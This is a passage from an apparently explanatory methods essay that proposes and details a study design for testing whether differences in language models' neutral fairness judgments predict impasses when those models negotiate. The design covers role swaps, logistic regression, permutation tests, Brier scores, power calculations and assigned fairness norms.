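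That decision is the hardest, because a model may appeal to fairness only as a bargaining tactic. For a more direct test than reading the transcript, researchers can reopen the conversation at the last offer, tell the refusing model that the offer is final and that refusing it means getting zero, and repeat this several times. If the model now usually accepts, it was holding out for a better offer. If it still refuses and objects to the split, the offer was probably below the minimum it would accept. Nobody appears to have tried this on failed negotiations between language models. The test also changes the situation slightly, since a model may take the warning as a hint that it should accept.

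A researcher can check whether the turn limit prevented a deal by giving the models more turns. If they soon settle, it did. The researcher should label such a case a timeout but keep it in the data, because a large fairness gap may have slowed the models down. This requires a complete record of both sides' offers. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a Qwen 2.5 model representing a shipper raised its offer from $2,800 to $2,975, and the other side still refused on the last turn. The study stored only the language model's offers, so a reader can't tell how far apart the two sides were.

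A language model can label the transcripts first, but people should check its labels. When Yao and colleagues compared their labelling model with human readers on 40 rounds, agreement beyond chance was around 0.4 or higher for every label except one, which scored 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is good enough for exploring a large dataset but too unreliable when the result depends on a few dozen failures. Two people could read that many transcripts in full, without knowing any pair's fairness gap, so that the forecast can't influence how they explain a failure.

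## How can the prediction be tested?

No study published by late 2026 appears to have asked language models for neutral fairness judgments and then counted impasses between the same models. Hosseini and Khanna collected fairness judgments, as did *Fair Like Us?*, but neither study ran negotiations. Yadav and colleagues and *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counted failures, but they told the players how fair to be rather than asking for their judgments. The following design is therefore a proposal, and its worked examples use invented results.

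### Do models act on what they say?

Research on other kinds of behaviour gives some reason to expect the forecast to fail. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards specific tasks, such as a risky card game, and then had them do the tasks. When the questions and the task shared a conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks, about as strong as the correlation between people's intentions and actions. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation.

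With separate conversations, the correlation between self-description and behaviour fell from 0.67 to 0.53 in a task about expressing confidence honestly, and from 0.47 to −0.07 in one about yielding to other people's opinions. In the yielding task, the models described themselves in much the same way in both set-ups, but their behaviour changed, apparently because their earlier answers had influenced it while still in view. A researcher who asked the fairness question at the start of the negotiation itself would probably get a high correlation for the same reason. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for predicting how a model will behave in use.

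These results leave open whether fairness gaps predict impasses, because the correlations describe variation within each model, while the fairness gap depends on differences between models. The researchers varied the temperature, the random seed and the standing instructions, and checked whether a model's answers and behaviour rose and fell together. A model that always says about 67% and always holds out for about 67% would show no correlation in that test, but its behaviour would still be easy to predict.

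Comparisons between models are not encouraging either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait, even in scenarios written to match the descriptions closely. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, verbosity was the only trait on which self-description and behaviour agreed. But a fairness judgment is much more specific than a personality rating, since it gives an amount for the same dispute the model will negotiate. Kocielnik and colleagues found that specific questions predicted behaviour far better than broad personality questions, which predicted almost nothing even within a shared conversation.

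### Setting up the negotiations

The study needs about ten models, from as many developers as possible, and several cases with different claims. In every case in the next table, the budget is 2050 points and the claims total 2490. The last column shows the result of Birkeland and Tungodden's formula with an ordinary human concern for fairness (β = 8). It assumes that the larger claimant considers the proportional split fair and the smaller claimant considers an equal split fair.

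| Claims | Proportional split, larger claimant | Gap if the other side favours an equal split | Deals both would accept, larger claimant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1245 and 1245 | 50% | 0 points | 30.5% to 69.5% |
| 1660 and 830 | 67% | 17 points | 43.6% to 69.5% |
| 1980 and 510 | 80% | 30 points | 54.0% to 69.5% |
| 2240 and 250 | 90% | 40 points | 62.1% to 69.5% |

Even the 40-point gap leaves some acceptable deals, but they span only about seven points, so the models could easily miss them. The 17-point case alone would be a weak test. The case with equal claims should produce no fairness gaps, so it shows how often the models fail to agree for other reasons.

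The researcher uses the elicitation script to collect all the judgments and calculates the gaps before any model negotiates. If all ten models give nearly the same answers, the researcher should look for other models. Choosing models by their judgments at this stage doesn't bias the result, because nobody has seen an outcome.

Each negotiation then starts in two new conversations. Both models learn the claims, the budget, which claimant they represent, that each side gets zero without a deal, and that they have six offers in total. The larger and smaller claimants each make the first offer in half the sessions. An accepted offer is binding. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), models submitted offers through a command separate from their messages, so a price mentioned in conversation could not be mistaken for an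 offer. The same arrangement would suit this study.

Filling in a single template with different numbers is safer than having a model invent new stories. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked an early GPT-3 model for scenarios with the structure of particular economic games. Human checkers accepted only 29% of its dictator and ultimatum games. A current model would probably do better, but a small mistake in a story can still change the problem. For example, if a story suggests that the two departments will share budgets again next year, refusing a deal now may be a sensible way to build a reputation.

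The researcher should also include a few cases where walking away is the right choice, such as the one where each side has an outside offer of 1100 points. Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for stronger models. A model that accepts almost anything will rarely reach an impasse, whatever it calls fair. These cases would identify such a model, but they should not count towards the impasse rate.

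Negotiations may also fail too rarely to test the prediction. The nine models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* agreed in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations, so only about 108 failed. A pilot with models outside the main study can show whether six offers produce enough impasses to analyse. After the pilot and before the main negotiations begin, the researcher fixes and publishes the number of offers, the rules for discarding sessions, the full statistical analysis plan and a forecast for every pairing.

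### Swapping the sides

The main test takes one pair of models at a time and compares its two arrangements. For models that answered 67% and 50% as outsiders, the gap is +17 percentage points in one arrangement and −17 in the other. If the theory is right, the pair should fail to agree more often when the gap is positive, for example in 14 of 100 sessions rather than 5.

Both arrangements involve the same two models, claims and rules. If one model is stubborn regardless of subject or client, its stubbornness raises both failure rates, so it can't explain the difference between them. The same is true if a model is bad at arithmetic, forgets what it agreed, or often breaks the required format. A study that only compared some pairs of models with others couldn't rule out these explanations.

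Swapping roles does not control for habits that a model shows on only one side. The 50% model might bargain unusually hard for any client with a weak claim, perhaps because its training encourages it to favor the weaker side. It would then cause more impasses as the smaller claimant, which is the arrangement with the positive gap, even if its view of a fair split did not affect how it bargained.

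Models have habits of this kind. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer got 70% of the gains on average when two copies of a Qwen model bargained, and 40% when two copies of an OpenAI model did. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when selling to other developers' models. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two agents bargain over road space, one for self-driving vehicles and the other for human-driven ones. When only one agent was told to be fair, the effect of the instruction depended on which kind of vehicle that agent represented, whatever the mix of traffic.

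Comparing cases with different claims removes some of this ambiguity. If the 50% model bargains harder for smaller claimants, the difference between the two arrangements should be about the same when the claims are 1660 and 830 as when they are 2240 and 250. If the fairness gap is responsible, the difference should grow as the gap goes from 17 points to 40. But the comparison can't rule out that the model bargains even harder for the smaller claimant as that claim shrinks. The own-side judgments help because they show whether the model's fairness judgments shift more on one side than on the other.

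### Each model against a copy of itself

The ten models should also negotiate against copies of themselves, where the neutral gap is zero. Copies can still fail to agree very often. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), Qwen3.7 Flash played both buyer and seller in 432 negotiations in English and Korean. Of these, 180 ended in agreement, 237 ended when one side gave up, and 15 ran out of turns. Each side had a private target, so giving up may sometimes have been reasonable.

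*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports another experiment, in which three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One copy asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to be put to a vote, and a single "no" left all three groups with a fallback payoff. Two of the four available plans benefited everyone, but the proposer chose one of them in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups gained under each plan, it chose one of those two in 31 of 60. The voters approved every plan that helped everyone. Whenever one group would have lost points under a plan, its representative voted against it. The copies therefore missed good deals because of the plans the proposer chose, and this could happen without any disagreement about fairness.

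If two copies of the same model often failed to agree, that would show that something other than the neutral gap causes many impasses. Their failure rate is an imperfect baseline for mixed pairs, though, because copies also share bargaining habits, and Yao and colleagues found that different models sometimes coordinated better than copies did. Self-play is more useful for testing own-side judgments. Two copies of a model with a large self-serving shift should fail to agree more often than two copies of a model that doesn't shift.

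### Ninety pairings, but only ten models

To combine all the pairs, a researcher can use logistic regression, which relates the probability of an event to several factors at once. For model i representing the larger claimant against model j in case k, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uᵢ + uⱼ + cₖ + b × gap

Here p is the probability of an impasse, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Each model has a term u for how prone it is to impasse on either side, and each case has a term c for how difficult it is. The test estimates b, the change in log-odds for each point of gap. When two models swap sides, the gap changes sign and the other terms stay the same, so the two arrangements differ in log-odds by 2 × b × gap. If a pair with a 17-point disagreement reaches an impasse 10% of the time in the positive arrangement and 5% in the negative one, b is about 0.022, and each additional ten points of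 gap raises the odds of an impasse by about 25%.

Giving each model two terms, one for each side, allows for side-specific habits but requires several cases. With a single case, the gap is one number belonging to the first model minus one number belonging to the second, so the side-specific terms could reproduce it exactly, and the data could not distinguish b from them. With several cases, the gaps change from case to case while the terms do not, so the estimate of b depends entirely on whether impasses follow those changes.

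The threshold theory also implies that an impasse should be about equally likely at a gap of −10 and a gap of −30, since both leave room for a deal. A second version of the equation could therefore set negative gaps to zero. The researcher should name one version as the main analysis in advance, to avoid reporting only the one that supports the prediction.

Ten models produce 90 ordered pairs, since each can represent the larger claimant against nine others. A standard regression would treat these pairs as 90 independent pieces of evidence about the gap, but in each case all 90 gaps come from ten judgments, and each judgment appears in 18 of them. Suppose nine models answer 67% and one answers 50%. Nine pairings then have a gap of +17 points, nine have a gap of −17, and the other 72 have a gap of zero. Every pairing with a positive gap has the same model on the smaller claimant's side. Running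 a thousand sessions of each pairing would establish precisely that this model reaches an impasse more often on that side than on the other, but that could happen for many reasons.

A permutation test takes account of this. The researcher randomly shuffles the ten models' sets of judgments among the models, recalculates b, and repeats this many times to see how often shuffled judgments predict impasses as well as the real ones. If nine models give the same judgments and one differs, there are only ten distinct ways to assign the judgments, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10 however many negotiations take place. If five models answer 67% and five answer 50%, there are 252 ways, and the p-value can fall to 0.004. Kocielnik and colleagues took a related precaution by resampling whole models to calculate margins of error. There may be fewer than ten independent sources if several models come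 from the same developer and share training methods.

### Forecasting models that were not in the fit

An equation can fit the pairs used to estimate it and still fail on new ones. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose testing AI systems in economic games before companies deploy them. They argue that a profile of a system's behaviour is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to estimate it. Likewise, the fairness gap should predict impasses between pairs of models that were not used to fit the equation.

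The researcher should leave out two models at a time, fit the equation to the 56 ordered pairs among the other eight, and forecast the two pairings between the models left out. There are 45 ways to choose two models from ten, so this produces a forecast for each of the 90 pairings from an equation fitted without either model. Leaving out random negotiations instead would not be enough, because the fit would already include a term for how often each model fails. When both models are left out, their terms are unknown, and the forecast has to treat them as average. A stricter version would also leave out the case that it forecasts. The most convincing test would use models released after the researcher had published the equation.

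The share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill when impasses are rare. If 10% of negotiations fail, someone who always forecasts a deal is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the models. The Brier score avoids this problem by using the forecast probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an impasse and the outcome, which is 1 for an impasse and 0 for a deal. Lower scores are better.

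Always forecasting a 0% chance of impasse gives a score of 0.10 when 10% of negotiations fail. Always forecasting 10% gives

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

This constant forecast is the baseline that the prediction must beat. The next table shows the best possible score, achieved by forecasting each pairing's true rate, in three situations where the overall rate is 10%.

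| True impasse rates | Best possible Brier score | Improvement on 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every pairing | 0.0900 | None |
| 5% for half the pairings, 15% for the other half | 0.0875 | 3% |
| 4% for five sixths of the pairings, 40% for the rest | 0.0720 | 20% |

In all three situations, every pairing is more likely than not to reach a deal, so the best yes-or-no forecast is always "deal" and is right 90% of the time. The Brier score does differ between the situations. A rise in the risk of impasse from 5% to 15% would be a striking finding in psychology, but knowing about it improves the score by only 3%.

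An overconfident forecast can also score worse than 0.09. When the true rate is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². If a pairing fails 40% of the time, forecasting 80% gives 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, while a constant 10% forecast gives 0.33. The researcher should therefore check whether pairings with higher forecasts fail more often, and also whether those with a forecast of about 40% fail about 40% of the time.

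### How many sessions?

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the approximate number of independent sessions in each arrangement is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two impasse rates.

| Impasse rates to tell apart | Sessions in each arrangement |
|---|---|
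| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 20% | about 70 |

With 430 sessions in each arrangement, the researcher would expect about 22 impasses at the lower rate and 43 at the higher one. If models fail as rarely as they did in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, even a doubling of the rate would take thousands of sessions to detect, as the first row shows.

These figures are for a comparison within one pair of models. The whole study would take 8,000 negotiations, with 20 sessions for each of the 100 pairings (including each model with a copy of itself) in each of the four cases. That is realistic, since Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 between five models, with every model playing buyer and seller against every other. If five models favour a proportional split and five an equal one, 25 pairs of models disagree. Each of these pairs plays 60 sessions per arrangement over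 the three cases with unequal claims, for a total of 1,500 per arrangement.

But the 1,500 sessions are not independent, because sessions between the same two models tend to end alike. If the outcomes of two sessions from the same pairing correlate at 0.05, then 60 sessions provide as much information as 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.05), or about 15, independent ones. The 1,500 sessions would be equivalent to about 380, slightly fewer than the 430 required to tell 5% from 10%. Some pairings also share a model, which reduces the number further. Adding models therefore helps more than adding sessions. Before starting, the researcher should simulate the whole study many times with assumed impasse rates and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect.

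### Does the gap beat simpler forecasts?

Even if the fairness gap predicts impasses, something easier to measure, such as past behaviour, might predict them better. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a statistical model to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer. They trained it on games between 13 leading language models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built at a hackathon. Its score was how often it rated a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen refused one, so guessing would score 0.5. In games about dividing money, the best version scored 0.67 without data from the agent's earlier games and 0.83 with data from 16 of them.

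That task was easier than forecasting an impasse, because the predictor knew the current offer and the conversation so far. Still, 16 practice games per model take less work than the 120 conversations that a neutral judgment requires. To make the comparison fair, each model could play 16 practice negotiations against a fixed opponent from outside the study, and the researcher could use its failure rate as a rival forecast. That rate can explain a difference between two arrangements of the same pair only if the researcher records it separately for each side the model plays. If the separate rates forecast the effect of the role swap as well as the gap does, toughness on a particular side would be a simpler explanation than fairness.

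The own-side gap is another rival predictor, and the human experiments suggest that it will predict impasses better than the neutral gap. If only the own-side gap predicts them, disagreement about fairness may still matter, but asking models to judge as outsiders would not be a good way to detect it.

Opening offers may also contain most of the useful information. Cosentino and colleagues concluded that the terms of their models' agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and little on what the contract terms were worth to each side. Yet a large opening demand doesn't necessarily predict deadlock. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, the model that captured the most value opened far from its limit, conceded gradually, and also closed the highest proportion of deals. The most accommodating model closed the fewest as a buyer. With only five models, this pattern could reflect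 other differences between them. Opening offers also come too late for a forecast made before bargaining, unless the researcher asks for them in a separate conversation.

The researcher can compare all these forecasts by their Brier scores on models left out of the fit, and then check whether adding the neutral gap to the best rival lowers the score. If the rival includes opening offers, the result is harder to interpret. A model may demand more because it considers more to be fair, in which case the gap leads to an impasse partly through the demand. The gap may then add nothing to an equation that already includes the demands, even though it started the conflict. This doesn't matter to somebody who only wants the best forecast, but it would mislead somebody who wanted to know why the negotiation failed. Hippel and Hoeppner's mediation analysis of the simulated lawsuit dealt with a similar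 chain of causes.

### Does the disagreement cause the impasse?

A successful forecast would not prove that disagreement about fairness causes the impasses. For example, some training methods might make a model both favour equal splits and refuse to compromise when bargaining for weak claimants. To test the cause, a researcher has to change what a model treats as fair while keeping everything else the same. In the case with claims of 1660 and 830, the researcher can do this by randomly assigning a fairness norm to each copy of a single model.

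| Larger claimant's norm | Smaller claimant's norm | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | Equal split | +17 points |
| Equal split | Proportional split | −17 points |
| Proportional split | Proportional split | 0 |
| Equal split | Equal split | 0 |

Because all the negotiators are copies of the same model, they don't differ in skill or general stubbornness. If negotiations in the first row fail more often than those in the second, the assigned norms are responsible. Comparing the third and fourth rows shows whether one norm leads to more failures than the other when both sides share it.

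Instructions have already affected how often models reach agreement. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, 750 of 1,080 negotiations over road space (69.4%) ended in agreement, and agreement was generally more common when at least one agent had a fairness-oriented objective than when both had aggressive ones. But an instruction to be aggressive probably changes how quickly an agent concedes as well as what it considers a fair share, so the instructions in the proposed experiment should be identical except for the rule.

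The instructions may also have too little effect. Chen and colleagues report that telling GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, or to follow Kantian reasoning, changed its average behaviour only modestly, while further training on a few hundred examples changed it much more. It is better to check whether the instructed model's offers have changed than to ask it what is fair, because it may repeat the assigned norm without acting on it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that giving models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behaviour match.

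Even a clear effect would only show that conflicting norms can cause impasses. A model may treat an assigned norm as an order from its client and defend it more firmly than any view it would express on its own. The role swap between unmodified models is a better test of whether the norms they already have are strong enough to cause impasses.

### Results that would count against the method

The researcher should write down in advance which results would count against the prediction, including the size below which a difference between the two arrangements would not be useful.

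| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The two arrangements fail about equally often, and the margin of error excludes any useful difference | The neutral gap doesn't predict impasses at the sizes tested |
| The arrangements differ by the same amount whether the gap is 17 points or 40 | Side-specific habits are the likelier explanation |
| Impasses increase with the size of the disagreement, whichever model is on which side | The models have trouble combining different principles, and excessive demands are not the reason |
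| The effect disappears when the researcher drops one model | The finding is about that model |
| Forecasts for models left out of the fit score no better than a constant forecast | The gap is no use for predicting new pairings, even if the average effect is real |
| Past failure rates score as well, and adding the gap doesn't help | The fairness question is unnecessary |

Some results would be inconclusive. If 98.9% of the 8,000 negotiations ended in agreement, there would be about 88 impasses across 100 pairings, and the margin of error would be too wide to rule out a useful effect. The plan should set a minimum number of impasses and a minimum number of pairs with clearly different judgments. If the study falls below either minimum, it should count as a failed attempt to run the test.
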